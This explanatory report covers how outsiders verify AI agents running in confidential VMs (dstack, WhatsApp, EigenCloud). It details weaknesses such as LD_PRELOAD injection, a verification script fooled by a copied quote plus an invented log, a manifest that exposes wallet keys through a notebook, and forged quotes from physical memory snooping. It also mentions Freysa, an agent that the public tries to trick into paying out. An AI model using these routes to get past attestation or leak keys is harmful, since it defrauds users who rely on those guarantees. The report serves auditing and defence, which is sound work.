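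The service accepted any variable in the file, including `LD_PRELOAD`, which specifies extra code to load. Someone who controlled the disk could therefore have made the service load outside code with root privileges. That code could have replaced the main program with an altered copy that sent users' messages out in its logs. The user's phone would still have accepted the attestation, because the measured software was the right version.

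Trail of Bits listed this issue as TOB-WAPI-13 and rated it high in severity and medium in difficulty. The CVMs that ran models on graphics processors (GPUs) had the same weakness. An attacker needed access to the host or the ability to change the disk image. Most strangers would have had neither, but some of Meta's engineers could have had such access, and Meta had promised to protect users from its own engineers.

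zkSecurity gave dstack's replaceable variables only a medium rating, and the difference seems justified. dstack discarded any variable that the manifest did not list, so a host could use `LD_PRELOAD` only if a deployer had permitted it by name. WhatsApp's CVMs had no such list.

After Meta's repair, the environment file may contain only a fixed set of variables. Each value may have at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. Because slashes are excluded, a value can't give the full path of a file to load. Trail of Bits' later account describes a check for dangerous variables such as `LD_PRELOAD`, but a fixed set is stricter, because it also excludes dangerous variables that nobody thought to ban.

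The character rules would not stop every harmful value, because a server name such as `example.com` uses only permitted characters. The repair therefore also depends on allowing only variables that can't redirect private data. Hess and colleagues recommended that, in the long term, Meta avoid passing outside data through environment variables and give each program a configuration file instead.

### Hardware tables and checks without consequences

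Meta also fixed a related fault in the handling of ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware it has and can contain small programs that the system runs while it starts. Hess and colleagues found that the host could add tables that the launch measurement did not cover, and that programs in those tables could read and write the CVM's memory. They also rated this issue high severity. Meta adopted a new bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, which compares the tables with an expected hash. The launch measurement covers that hash, so the host can no longer substitute different tables unnoticed.

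Measuring suits the hardware tables because Meta knows in advance what they should contain. Some other inputs vary between machines or change while the CVM is running, so a measurement made at launch can't cover all their exact contents. The CVM has to check those inputs when they arrive.

The audit also found checks that were missing or had no effect. CVMs that used GPUs did not verify the GPUs' attestations, so they could have sent users' messages to a processor that did not protect them. Trail of Bits rated this issue high-severity, and Meta made the CVM check the GPUs before starting the main program. In a low-severity issue, the CVM checked certain files against a public log, but the main program could start even if the check failed. Meta changed this so that the main program does not start after a failed check.

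### Meta's design in October 2026

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025; third version 20 October 2026) describes a more elaborate system of checks. The processor's launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel command line and the small start-up file system. The start-up file system contains the main file system's hash and uses it to check that file system. The main file system contains a package loader, which checks each additional package against a list of expected hashes.

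The host also supplies a proof that each package's hash is in a log kept by another company, currently Cloudflare. The CVM includes these proofs in the attestation it sends to the user's phone, and the phone does not connect if any proof is missing or invalid. The CVM loads the application's container only once, so Meta has to restart the CVM to run a different version of the application.

The CVM still receives files from the host through two channels. One carries files needed only at start-up and closes before the first user's request arrives. The other stays open for files that Meta must refresh, such as the list of software versions it has withdrawn. Software in the CVM validates each file before copying it in. This fits the rule in Trail of Bits' account, since Meta measures what it can set in advance and checks the rest on arrival.

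Meta states that it measures all "security-critical, externally loaded artifacts" and gives each its own entry in the log. Meta has to decide which files are security-critical, and Phala made a similar judgement when it left two configuration files unmeasured. Meta's list is broad and includes the AI models and the system prompts, which are the standing instructions given to a model, but Meta keeps the contents of both private. An outsider can confirm from the log that Meta has recorded a prompt's hash but can't read the prompt.

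## How an outsider checks an attestation for these faults, 2026

Anyone with an ordinary computer and free software can check an agent on dstack for most of these faults if the deployer publishes the manifest and provides a web address that returns the agent's quote, event log and machine configuration. Phala's *Verify the Platform* lists the web address as a prerequisite.

Each check relies on the one before it, so the order matters. The quote is evidence only if its signature is genuine, the event log only if its replay matches the quote, and the manifest only if its hash matches the one in the log.

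### Signature, revocation and freshness

The follower first chooses a random number, called a nonce, and asks the agent for a quote with that number in the report data field. A quote saved earlier can't contain the number, because the follower has only just chosen it. Phala's *End-to-End Attestation Verification* uses a 32-byte nonce, which fills half the field.

dstack also issues TLS certificates that carry a quote, but a follower who relies on one gets no such proof of freshness. Bluethroat Labs raised this in January 2026, and Phala kept the design, arguing that an attacker could exploit it only by extracting the certificate's private key from a production CVM. That is a good answer for a CVM nobody can enter. If the deployer has a root terminal inside, extracting the key may take one command.

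The follower then checks the signature, either by running dcap-qvl locally or by sending the quote to Phala's web service. The web service is quicker but requires the follower to trust Phala's answer.

A mathematically correct signature is worthless if someone has stolen the key used to make it. Intel publishes lists of certificates it has revoked for this and other reasons. In 2025, zkSecurity found that the dcap-qvl library never consulted these lists, although Intel's documentation includes doing so among the minimum checks. The auditors downloaded one of the lists that June and found several certificates revoked for key compromise. Phala has since added the check, so anyone verifying an attestation needs a current copy of the library. The result should also show the status `UpToDate`, which means the machine has Intel's latest security patches.

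### The debug field and the operating system

The first byte of the TDX attributes should be 0x00. dcap-qvl rejects a quote with debugging on, so an outsider who uses it to verify the signature normally gets this check too. Someone using other software should check the byte directly.

The outsider next checks the boot measurements. This requires the operating system version and the size of the virtual machine, because RTMR0 changes with the number of processors and the amount of memory. A command-line tool, dstack-mr, then calculates the expected values of MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2. For a machine with four processors and 4 GB of memory, the command is `dstack-mr measure -c 4 -m 4G` followed by the image's metadata file.

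Phala's dstack-verifier automates this comparison, but the follower still has to check which image it used. The verifier takes the image's hash from the agent's own reply, downloads the matching image from dstack's releases, and calculates the registers from that. If the deployer launched a development image, the verifier may download that same image, and the registers will match. The follower should therefore choose a production release independently and compare the quote with the registers calculated from that release. In February 2026 Phala told people running dstack themselves to upgrade to version 0.5.6, so that version is a sensible minimum.

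AMD attestations have different fields but need the same checks. Lit Protocol's *Chain of trust* describes a verifier for dstack on SEV-SNP that rejects any machine with debugging on. The verifier recalculates a single launch measurement from the firmware, kernel, start-up file system and kernel command line. The application's identity is in a separate signed field, HOST_DATA, which must equal the hash of a document describing the application.

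### The event log and the manifest

The follower now replays the RTMR3 events and compares the result with the register in the quote. If they match, the follower can safely read the compose hash from the log and compare it with a hash of the published manifest. Anyone hashing the raw file needs its exact text, since one extra space changes the hash.

The log displays the compose hash in readable form, which makes the replay easy to skip. The "Complete verification script" in Phala's end-to-end guide skips it and takes the compose hash from the log as the server sent it. The script also compares the nonce with a `report_data` field that arrives next to the quote, when it should read the copy inside the quote. Intel's signature covers neither the hash as sent nor the separate `report_data` field.

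Someone with an ordinary server and no enclave could therefore copy a genuine quote from another machine and return it with an invented log, a matching manifest, and the nonce they had just received. The script would print "All checks passed". The guide refers readers elsewhere for how to replay the log, but developers tend to copy the script without the caveat. Phala's page on verifying applications says that its software kit has no replay function for outside verifiers, and directs them to its verifier's source code or to its Trust Center software.

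### Reading the Jupyter manifest

The notebook manifest in zkSecurity's audit can pass all of these checks, but an outsider might have trouble obtaining it. Phala's script looks for the manifest in the machine's "TCB info", a description of the software the machine trusts, and this manifest sets `public_tcbinfo` to false. The deployer would have to publish the file some other way.

| Line in the manifest | What it permits | Who benefits |
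|---|---|---|
| `image: quay.io/jupyter/base-notebook` | Running whatever image currently has the `latest` tag | Whoever controls the image's registry account |
| `user: root`, `GRANT_SUDO=yes` | Root commands in the container without a password | Anyone logged in to the notebook |
| `"8888:8888"` | Connections to the notebook's login page | Anyone with the address |
| `/:/host/` | Reading and changing the CVM's files | Anyone logged in to the notebook |
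| `/var/run/tappd.sock`, `/var/run/dstack.sock` | Requests for the application's keys and quotes | Anyone logged in to the notebook |
| `driver: journald` | Storing output in the CVM's system journal | Nobody outside, by itself |
| `"kms_enabled": true` | Keys that survive updates | Any later version that the KMS accepts |
| `"tproxy_enabled": true` | Internet traffic through dstack's gateway | Anyone with the address |
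| `"public_logs": true` | Reading the notebook's output | The deployer, and anyone else who can open the log address |
| `"public_sysinfo": true` | Reading details of the system | Anyone who can open the status page |
| `"public_tcbinfo": false` | Keeping the TCB info off public pages | A deployer who wants the manifest private |
| `"allowed_envs": ["API_KEY"]` | Setting one variable from outside | The deployer, who knows the value, and a host that replaces it |

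The remaining lines give the name and format version or leave optional features off. `tappd` and `tproxy` are older names for dstack's guest agent and gateway.

Several lines in the deployment settings together give a stranger the agent's keys, though no single line does. The stranger opens the public log and finds the login token that Jupyter prints when it starts. They enter the token on port 8888, open a terminal, and read `/host/dstack/.appkeys.json`, where dstack saves the keys from the KMS. The deployer can do the same, and so can the host if it has access to the log.

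A follower who searched the manifest for dangerous words would miss part of this. The string `docker.sock` doesn't appear in it, but the notebook can reach the Docker socket because the socket is a file in the CVM and the whole file system is mounted. Similarly, the compose file never passes the `API_KEY` variable to the notebook, but dstack writes the decrypted variables to a file that appears in the notebook's container as `/host/dstack/.host-shared/.decrypted-env`.

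Docker's *Trust model for Compose files* lists other fields to look for, none of which this manifest uses. `privileged` gives a container full access to the machine, `cap_add` gives it particular powers, and `devices` gives it particular hardware. `network_mode: host` lets it share the machine's network, and `pid: host` lets it see the machine's other programs. In Docker's documentation, the "host" is the machine that runs Docker, which on dstack is the CVM, so these fields give whoever controls the container power over the enclave.

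Docker also warns about `include` and `extends`, which bring in settings from other files, possibly on a remote server. The compose hash covers the reference to such a file but not its contents, unless the reference contains a digest. Someone could therefore add an SSH server by changing one of these files after the follower had read a harmless-looking manifest. The command `docker compose config` prints the full configuration with these files included. It can also read files on the follower's computer, so it is best to run it on a machine with nothing private.

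To make this manifest suitable for an agent with a wallet, the deployer would have to close the notebook's port, remove the file system mount, turn off the public logs and pin the image to its digest. The agent could keep a dstack socket, since it needs one to request its keys. These changes would leave the notebook with very little use, which is appropriate for an agent.

### From the image to its source code

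An outsider can't trace the Jupyter deployment past the image line of its manifest, because neither the quote nor the manifest identifies the image that the CVM downloaded. If the line contained a digest, the outsider could fetch that exact image and try to connect it to published source code. A reference with both a tag and a digest, such as `nginx:latest@sha256:...`, is also acceptable because Docker uses the digest.

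The most convincing way to check that an image matches its source code is to rebuild it and get the same digest. This fails for many projects because ordinary builds include dates and other details that change each time. A project that builds its images on GitHub can use Sigstore, a signing system that links an image to the commit and the automated workflow that produced it. The outsider then relies on GitHub to have run the build honestly.

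*Verifying TEE Applications* describes a third method, which Phala uses for its own KMS and gateway. The whole build runs inside a verified dstack machine, starting from a specific commit, and a quote includes the measurements of the result. This protects the build from interference without requiring it to be repeatable.

These methods establish which code is running. Someone then has to read that code, because the manifest would not show whether the agent hands over its wallet key when it receives a certain message.

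### The KMS policy and earlier versions

A sound agent can still lose its keys if the KMS gives them to another program. The event log's `key-provider` event identifies the KMS by a hash of its root public key. dstack-verifier extracts this identity but doesn't check the KMS, which is a separate enclave with its own quote, operating system and manifest. According to Phala, a follower has to verify all of those too, or use the Trust Center software, which automates the checks.

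The policy of a production KMS is in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain whose records anyone can read. The DstackApp contract lists the compose hashes that may receive an application's keys. The DstackKms contract lists the permitted operating system images and KMS instances. Since the agent is running, DstackApp almost certainly allows its current compose hash, so it is more useful for a follower to check what else the policy allows. For instance, a development image on the operating system list would let the deployer relaunch the agent with SSH.

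To check the application's history, the follower can list every `ComposeHashAdded` event recorded by the DstackApp contract. Each event identifies a version that could at some point receive the agent's keys. The follower then has to get the manifest for each hash and read it as carefully as the current one, because a single permissive version would have been enough to leak the keys. This is tedious for an agent with thirty updates.

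By default, dstack uses the first 20 bytes of the first manifest's hash as the application identifier. If the current compose hash begins with the same 40 hexadecimal digits as the identifier, the agent is running its original manifest. Other versions may still have run in between, and the first launch may have used a different operating system image.

Followers should also check who can approve a new version. If the deployer's account alone controls the contract, the deployer can approve a version and launch it within minutes. A contract that requires several people's signatures or imposes a delay (a timelock) gives followers a chance to object. Phala's *Multisig governance* explains that the CVM keeps running the old version until the update is complete, so a follower who watches the contract may see a new hash before the update takes effect. That warning is useful only if the deployer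 publishes the new manifest during the delay.

The Jupyter manifest enables a KMS but doesn't specify which one. If the deployer used the test KMS from dstack's mid-2025 README, there may be no contract to check, and any altered version could have received the same keys.

### Where each fault shows

A follower who has only the quote can rule out just two of the faults below, debug mode and a development image.

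| Fault | Where it shows | What the verifier needs | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug mode | Attributes byte in the quote | The quote | The setting in earlier launches |
| Development image | RTMR2 | Values calculated from a production image | Whether anyone logged in |
| SSH installer or admin interface | Manifest, sometimes only the code | The manifest and the code | Who can log in, and who has |
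| Mounted file system or socket | Manifest | The manifest | What anyone did with the access |
| Public container logs | `public_logs` in the manifest | The manifest, and the code to learn what it prints | Who read the logs |
| Secrets printed on the serial console | Pre-launch script | The manifest and the operating system's source code | What the host saved |
| Secrets supplied by the deployer | Names in `allowed_envs` | The manifest, often the code too | The values and any copies |
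| Variables replaced by the host | No measurement | The manifest and code, to see whether they would reject a replacement | The values in use |
| Unmeasured settings file | No measurement | The code, to see how it uses the file | The file's contents |
| Image named by a tag | Manifest | The manifest | Which image is running |
| KMS that accepts any version | `key-provider` event and the KMS's own attestation | The KMS's policy | Which other versions received the keys |
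| Test entry left in a key-release policy | The policy | The contract's records, or a published copy of a private policy | Whether anyone used the entry |
| Earlier version with looser settings | The contract's approval history | The old manifests | Whether the version ran and what it disclosed |

### What no amount of checking reveals

If the deployer withholds the manifest, the follower can confirm the hardware and the operating system but learns almost nothing about who can access the agent. Deployers sometimes withhold the manifest because it contains a secret, as TEE_HEE's makers did, but they can now use encrypted variables for secrets instead. It seems fair to treat a withheld manifest as a failed check for an agent that is supposed to be beyond its deployer's reach.

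An outsider cannot see the values of secret variables even when everything else is public, and a variable's name only hints at what it holds. The deployer can reduce this problem by writing settings that are safe to publish, such as server addresses, directly into the manifest and encrypting only real secrets.

No check on the enclave can detect copies of a secret made before launch. The only good evidence is where a credential came from, so an outsider has to look in the code for where the agent creates or replaces it.

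Followers are most likely to overlook that checks on a running agent don't show what an earlier launch under the same identity may have exposed. Suppose a deployer tests an agent one evening with the Jupyter manifest and copies the wallet key from the notebook, then approves a clean manifest the next morning with a digest, closed logs and no open ports. dstack derives keys from the application's identity, so the new version gets the same wallet. The deployer can still spend the agent's money even though every check on the running agent succeeds.

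If the KMS had a contract, the contract's history would list the evening's compose hash but not what happened in the notebook. If the old manifest is unavailable or permitted access, the follower can't rule out a copy of the keys. The deployer can solve this by launching the clean version under a new application identifier. The KMS then derives different keys, and the agent moves its funds to a wallet that no earlier version could open.

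### Verification tools and guides in 2026

In February 2026, Phala made the early checks harder to get wrong. It tightened the signature and patch checks and deprecated `is_valid`, a single yes-or-no answer from dstack-verifier, so that developers would have to consider the machine's security status separately. *Verify the Platform* still tells readers to look for `is_valid: true`. Phala also corrected its Trust Center, which had displayed GPU attestations without verifying NVIDIA's certificates.

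The stricter defaults don't automatically apply to the release of keys. An application owner has to upgrade the contract to make it require the `UpToDate` status, so a follower can't assume that an older contract requires it. None of the February changes concern what a manifest permits.

Phala's *Complete Chain of Trust* is the fullest checklist for dstack, covering the KMS, the contracts and the origin of container images. It also offers a proof by contradiction that a CVM which passes every item has "no security gaps". According to the proof, an attacker must modify some component, and every modification changes a measurement or fails another check, so no attack can succeed.

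The Jupyter manifest is a counterexample to this argument. As printed, it fails the checklist because its image has no digest. With a digest added, it would pass, assuming the remaining items are in order. The deployer could then log in to the notebook through a port that the measured manifest opens and read the keys without modifying anything. The checklist covers image digests but not ports, mounts, logs or permitted variables. zkSecurity had recommended in 2025 that Phala write guidance for users on assessing a CVM and add intentional backdoors to its threat model, and Phala expanded its documentation in response.

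Andrew Miller, one of dstack's original contributors, has published *Auditing a project*, a set of instructions that focuses on the program and that a human or a coding agent can follow. It is part of dstack-webhost, a system for hosting several small web applications on one CVM. The auditor finds the project's central promise, works out what must always be true for the promise to hold, and traces every input that could make that false. Then they run a copy of the application on their own computer and try to break it, for example by sending malformed requests, giving it the wrong time, or replacing its stored data with an older version.

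Miller's example is an application that keeps a message sealed until a chosen date. The auditor requests the key before, at and after the release time, and replaces one of the application's clocks with one set to a future time. The report records each attempt, what the auditor left out, and how confident the auditor is. A similar audit of an agent could test whether any message makes the agent print its wallet key.

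The method takes dstack and the hosting software as given, so the auditor has to check for debug mode, a development image or a weak KMS policy separately. In April 2026, dstack-webhost's *RFC* listed two gaps in the system's own checks. Nobody had connected its CVMs to a smart contract that would identify the operator, and its verification tool did not yet read the measurements in a quote. The system's audit log begins only when a developer promotes an application from development to attested mode, so it omits earlier events.

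A draft Ethereum standard, ERC-733, proposes grading enclave deployments from Stage 0 to Stage 3. The draft's announcement, *ERC-TBA*, describes the stages as a way to evaluate a deployment's maturity and mentions more than 35 existing implementations, including dstack. It doesn't give the criteria for each stage, and a follower would learn little from an agent's stage number without those criteria and evidence that the agent meets them. The number 733 is provisional because, as a reply to the announcement points out, Ethereum's editors assign the numbers, not authors.

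### Forged quotes

All of these checks assume that only a real enclave can produce a valid quote, but someone with physical access to a server can break that assumption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, IEEE poster, 2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. They used the repeated patterns to recover an attestation key on an Intel machine whose status was `UpToDate`.

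With that key, they could sign quotes containing any measurements they chose, for software running outside any enclave. They demonstrated attacks on BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, and on two dstack applications, one of which hosts Jupyter notebooks. A forged quote can show debugging disabled, a production image and a correct compose hash, and it passes every check in the procedure.

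Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking where the machine is. Some services now ask for evidence that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific processors on a list. This matters most for an agent on a server in its deployer's home, because the deployer is the person followers want to exclude and can open the case.

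## How often launched agents have had these faults, to December 2026

Nobody appears to have published a census of launched enclave agents, or audits of a sample of them, by December 2026, so the share with any of these faults is unknown. Forough (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, surveyed designs and defences for agents that use enclaves and found "no broadly established end-to-end framework" that combines them for production use. The only evidence of how common the faults are comes from individual projects' disclosures and studies of other enclave software.

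### What individual agents have made public

To clear an agent of these faults, an outsider needs its quote, its manifest or the equivalent on another platform, source code that matches the running image, and an account of where its secrets came from. TEE_HEE's makers published the quote and the source code but withheld the compose file. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that the file contained a second container or an open port, though nobody has shown that it did. The only access the makers are known to have planned is the password release they announced at launch.

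Phala presents Spore.fun, which it calls an "AI Swarm", in a chapter headed "The End Game is Unruggable AI Agent". In cryptocurrency slang, a project is unruggable if its makers can't run off with the money. Checking that promise would require the swarm's attestation quotes and manifests, the operating system images it ran on, and the origin of its credentials. None of these is established for Spore.fun or for aiPool, another crypto agent associated with enclaves, so neither can be judged.

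More information is available about Freysa, an agent launched in November 2024 that holds prize money and invites the public to trick it into paying out. According to onchainlu's newsletter article *Freysa*, which has figures from February 2025, the agent's private keys are in AWS Nitro Enclaves and its code updates are public. Anyone can use a verification portal to check an attestation for Freysa's collection of digital art, but an attestation for the program that made the art would not show which enclave image held the prize wallet.

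Freysa's updates need approval from a minimum number of committee members. The running enclave then checks the new one's attestation and passes it the agent's memory, and the new enclave generates fresh keys. Generating fresh keys avoids a problem with dstack, where a key leaked by an early test version still works after an update. It doesn't help if the committee approves a version that leaks its own keys. Onchainlu doesn't give the committee's size or how many votes an update needs. People also pay for the agent's API keys, so somebody outside the enclave probably holds those.

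Freysa's public challenges had awarded over $103,000 by then. These payouts are not evidence of a configuration fault, because a player can persuade the agent to sign a payment with a wallet key that the enclave has kept secret.

A public attestation page can also make an agent look better checked than it is. Phala's page *agent C-3PO*, online in March 2025, gave the agent's overall status as "Verified" and marked the Intel hardware, the system measurements and the KMS certificate as verified. The entry for the application itself read "Coming Soon". A visitor could confirm that some program was running in a real enclave, but the page had no result for the application check, which would show whether the deployer could get into the enclave.

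### The EigenCloud agents of 2026

EigenCloud has publicised the largest group of named agents, on three pages. The agents run on its hosting service, EigenCompute, which relies on Google Confidential Space for attestation. EigenCloud received more than 40 entries for a challenge in February 2026, and *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* describes its five favourites. *Your AI Agent Could Be Lying. These 15 Can't* presents 15 more demos, and *The sovereign AI agent era is here* lists 22 agents, most of which also appear on the other two pages. Going by their descriptions, the three pages cover 25 different agents.

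The three pages mostly contain the projects' own claims, despite the promise of proof in their titles. EigenCloud lists a code repository for each of the 15 demos, but none of the pages includes an attestation token, which a follower would need to see whether an agent was running Google's production image or its debug image.

The platform made such tokens hard to get. EigenCloud's *Architecture* says that an attestation identifies the exact container image with access to an application's key. But according to EigenCloud's *TEE Attestation*, a preview page from November 2025, users could verify an application's boot attestation only if the application signed it and posted it to a blockchain. In mid-2026, EigenCloud still listed public attestation endpoints and reproducible builds as features in development.

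Some of the claims are hard to assess. EigenCloud writes that the code running in Sealed, a demo for comparing salaries, is "provably the public code on GitHub". Proving that would require rebuilding the image from the public code and getting a match, or similar evidence, because the attestation alone doesn't link the image to its source code.

The pages give few details about secrets. Alfred, a personal assistant and one of the five favourites, keeps its API keys and wallet keys encrypted until the enclave unlocks them. This protects them from someone who searches the server, but EigenCloud doesn't explain who created the keys. Alfred also attaches a hash of its instructions to every reply. The hash is useful only to someone who has verified Alfred's program, since an altered program could keep sending the old hash.

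Another demo, Health Agent, answers questions about a user's health records. EigenCloud says the agent is built so that "the operator physically cannot read your data", then discloses that the first version sends its prompts to Anthropic. If the deployer's Anthropic account shows past prompts, the deployer can read some of the data there.

All these agents also depend on EigenLabs, the company that runs the KMS. EigenCloud's *Privacy* says that "Even EigenLabs can't see" developers' encrypted variables, but EigenCloud's page on trust says that EigenLabs can theoretically decrypt them during the service's alpha phase. The second statement is more believable. This possible access matters most for an agent like Heirloom, which holds a user's wallet recovery phrase so that it can distribute the money after the user's death. Heirloom encrypts the phrase with a key derived from a secret that the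 platform supplies.

### The one fault on record

Mnemonic Hunt is a paid puzzle game in which players try to reconstruct the 24-word phrase that controls a prize wallet. The platform generates the phrase inside the enclave, and EigenCloud writes that nobody, including the administrator, knows it.

The game's author had also built GuardX, a tool that reconstructs an application's deployed code from public records and has an AI model audit it. When the author ran GuardX on Mnemonic Hunt, the game scored 5 out of 100. GuardX reported that the game sent real words from the phrase to OpenAI while generating clues. The function that let an administrator empty the prize wallet required no login. Players who paid for clues about particular words got clues about random ones.

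The developer of both programs was checking their own work, and EigenCloud doesn't mention an independent review. But the developer had little reason to invent such an embarrassing result. The fault was in the application's code, so a follower who checked only the hardware, the image digest and the origin of the phrase would have missed it.

The table below summarises the record. "Unclear" means that the evidence described here neither shows a fault nor rules one out.

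| Agent | What is public | Image that ran | Secrets the deployer supplied | Fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE_HEE | Quote, source code and container image, but not the compose file | dstack 0.1.0 | API keys, and account passwords that the agent replaced | Unclear, apart from the announced password release |
| Spore.fun | Not established | Not established | Not established | Unclear |
| aiPool | Not established | Not established | Not established | Unclear |
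| Freysa | Code updates and an attestation for its art | A Nitro image, not identified | Probably API keys | Unclear |
| agent C-3PO | Results for hardware, system and KMS | Not identified | Not stated | Unclear |
| Mnemonic Hunt | Source code | Not identified | Not stated, but the platform generated the prize phrase | Shown |
| 14 other EigenCloud demos | Source code | Not identified | Mostly not stated | Unclear |
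| 10 other EigenCloud agents | Descriptions | Not identified | Mostly not stated | Unclear |
| BlindGuard | Its own claims | Not identified | Not stated | Unclear |
| Sentinel | Image digest and a sample attestation | Identified by the digest | Not stated | Unclear |

The last two agents also use EigenCompute. BlindGuard, another entry in the February challenge, looks for security flaws in private code. *Audit code without ever seeing it* promises that the code never leaves the enclave, which would be false if the agent sent the code to an outside model provider. Sentinel comes from a different hackathon. Devfolio's *Sentinel* gives the image's digest and links to the attestation and a guide to verifying it, which is enough for an outsider to begin the checks, though they would still have to carry them out.

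The table covers 32 agents. One has a fault on record, and the evidence doesn't rule out a fault in any of the others, so the number with faults could be anywhere from one to 32. Checking the repositories could narrow that range, but the agents would still be a poor sample, since most are in the table only because a company promoted them. EigenCloud's list of 22 doesn't appear to include Mnemonic Hunt, the one agent with a known fault, so a researcher who sampled only from that list would have missed it.

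### A count from older enclave projects

*What You Trust Is Insecure* (Niu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a base rate. It examines open-source projects that use Intel SGX or ARM TrustZone for insecure practices. TrustZone is an enclave technology for ARM processors, which are common in phones, routers and other small devices.

They searched GitHub for terms and function names typical of enclave code and found 1,547 repositories. They removed 1,250 that had fewer than 10 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, then 40 tutorials and toy examples, and finally 16 that contained no real enclave code. Of the 241 projects left, 149 used SGX and 92 used OP-TEE, an open-source framework for TrustZone.

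Two of the researchers inspected each project separately, using official coding guidelines and earlier lists of enclave vulnerabilities. They first practised on a small group of projects to make their labelling consistent, and a third researcher checked the doubtful cases. The work took about 100 hours, or roughly 25 minutes per project. The researchers reported very high agreement on whether a repository really used an enclave (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect), but gave no agreement figure for whether its code was insecure.

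Niu and colleagues found at least one insecure practice in 61 of the 241 projects, or 25.3%.

| Insecure practice | Projects | Equivalent in an agent on a CVM |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded keys or initialization vectors | 25 | A key written into the container image or manifest |
| Secrets in logs | 19 | A password printed to the container log or console |
| Missing input validation | 11 | Careless handling of files or messages from the host |
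| Missing identity or attestation checks | 6 | A KMS that releases keys to any version |
| Hardcoded paths or constants | No count given | Usually harmless, and sometimes safer than an unmeasured setting |

An initialization vector is the same thing as the IV in dstack's encrypted variables, and with AES-GCM it must be different for every message. One project, BI-SGX, always used zero. If a program encrypts two messages *P*₁ and *P*₂ with the same key and vector, it combines both with the same stream of bits, and anyone who has the encrypted versions *C*₁ and *C*₂ can cancel that stream out:

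`C₁ XOR C₂ = P₁ XOR P₂`

Somebody who knows or guesses part of one message can then read the same part of the other, even though the key never left the enclave.

The logging faults closely resemble those in agents. One project printed its key with the line `IMSG("Key: %s", key_buf)`, which sent the key to the operating system the enclave was supposed to keep out. The researchers suspect that developers add such lines for testing and forget to remove them.

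The four categories with figures add up to exactly 61, the number of insecure projects, which would mean that no project was counted in two of them. Yet the researchers write that several issues "often co-occurred within the same project". They may have counted each project only under its main fault, in which case more than 19 projects could have leaked secrets in logs. Or 61 may be the number of faults, in which case there were fewer than 61 insecure projects, and there could be as few as 25, the size of the largest category, or about 10%. The text doesn't settle which is right, so the 25.3% figure is uncertain.

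### Why the 25% figure does not transfer to agents

Even if the figure is exactly right, it describes a different kind of software from agents. SGX and TrustZone developers usually write a small protected program and decide what passes between it and the rest of the machine. An agent's developer usually puts an ordinary container in a CVM. This avoids some older mistakes, such as copying data between the two parts without checking its length, but it brings in SSH servers, mounted file systems and changeable image tags, which the study didn't cover.

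The study also examined code, not running systems. A repository can show that a program prints a key, but not whether someone launched it in debug mode, chose a development image or kept a copy of the `.env` file. Some of the 61 projects may never have protected a real secret.

The selection excluded four-fifths of the repositories because they had too few stars, and it would probably have excluded many hackathon agents for the same reason. Among the remaining projects, the largest group, at 30%, was security for internet-connected devices. The 28 AI projects ran models inside enclaves to protect the models and their data, not to keep an agent's passwords from its deployer.

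The rate for agents could be higher or lower. Agent developers work with newer tools that handle much of the encryption for them, but they often build quickly and supply many passwords. Some agents probably print secrets, since developers of security software did so in at least 19 projects in the study.

### Faults in the frameworks

A deployer can get every setting right and still be exposed by a bug in the software that runs the containers. In *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four frameworks that run unmodified applications in enclaves: Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos, which use SGX, and Confidential Containers, which uses CVMs. They built a tool, TBouncer, that runs tests inside the enclave and compares them with what the host can observe.

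They found twelve new bugs and grouped the possible attacks into six types. Three of the bugs received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for known vulnerabilities. Some bugs corrupted memory or let the host crash the application. Others allowed a rollback, in which the host gives an application an old copy of its stored data. After a rollback, an agent might have no record of a payment it had already made and pay again.

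Liu and colleagues left out inactive, closed-source and immature frameworks, so they found these bugs in relatively well-maintained software. They did not test dstack. The twelve bugs in four frameworks also don't show what share of agents are exposed. Everyone who runs an affected version has the same bug, so the share would depend on how many agents use that version.

### Why audit totals are not rates

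zkSecurity reported 14 findings in dstack, and Trail of Bits reported 28 issues in WhatsApp's system. These are counts of problems in one system each, with no number of agents to divide them by.

The totals also depend on how long the auditors looked. zkSecurity's two consultants spent about three weeks each, or six weeks of work, and Trail of Bits spent twelve. Both audits found about 2.3 problems per week of work. The totals therefore don't show that WhatsApp's system was twice as faulty, though two audits are too few to establish a pattern.

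A total also gives equal weight to faults with very different reach. The firmware problem in dstack affected every machine that used the audited image, however careful its deployer had been, while the problem with image tags affected only deployers who used tags. Some issues may not need fixing. Trail of Bits notes that Meta deliberately left eight unfixed and gave a reason for each.

Even the number of findings in a single audit can be in doubt. Phala's *dstack Security Audit* gives 12 findings, but the zkSecurity report it summarizes gives 14.

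| Severity | zkSecurity's report | Phala's summary |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 7 | 6 |
| Low | 4 | 3 |
| Informational | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 12 |

Phala doesn't explain the difference. It may have left out two findings in dcap-qvl, the quote-checking library, which was outside the audit's official scope. The incomplete debug check was rated medium and the missing revocation check low, so removing them would give exactly Phala's figures.

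### How a census could work

A small team could probably take a census of launched agents using public data. It should probably count application identities, because one agent may run on several machines and go through many versions. It should include only agents whose makers claim that no human can reach the agent's keys or accounts, since a company that processes its own data may have good reason to keep SSH on.

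They could then draw a random sample from several lists. dstack applications can be registered on a blockchain, as *Verifying TEE Applications* describes, and Phala's *Trust Center* publicly lists verified applications. EigenCloud's list and the entries to its challenge would add agents on another platform. The blockchain records are the best starting point because they include applications that nobody chose to promote, but the researchers would have to work out which ones are agents.

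For each dstack agent, the researchers would fetch the quote, event log and manifest, and confirm that the manifest's hash matches the signed measurements. Phala's service returns quotes and event logs only for CVMs that are running and whose deployers have made this information public. This would bias the sample by leaving out failed agents and those whose deployers keep the information private. The Jupyter manifest from zkSecurity's audit, for example, sets `public_tcbinfo` to false. The researchers should ask those deployers for the files and keep their agents in the sample even if they don't reply.

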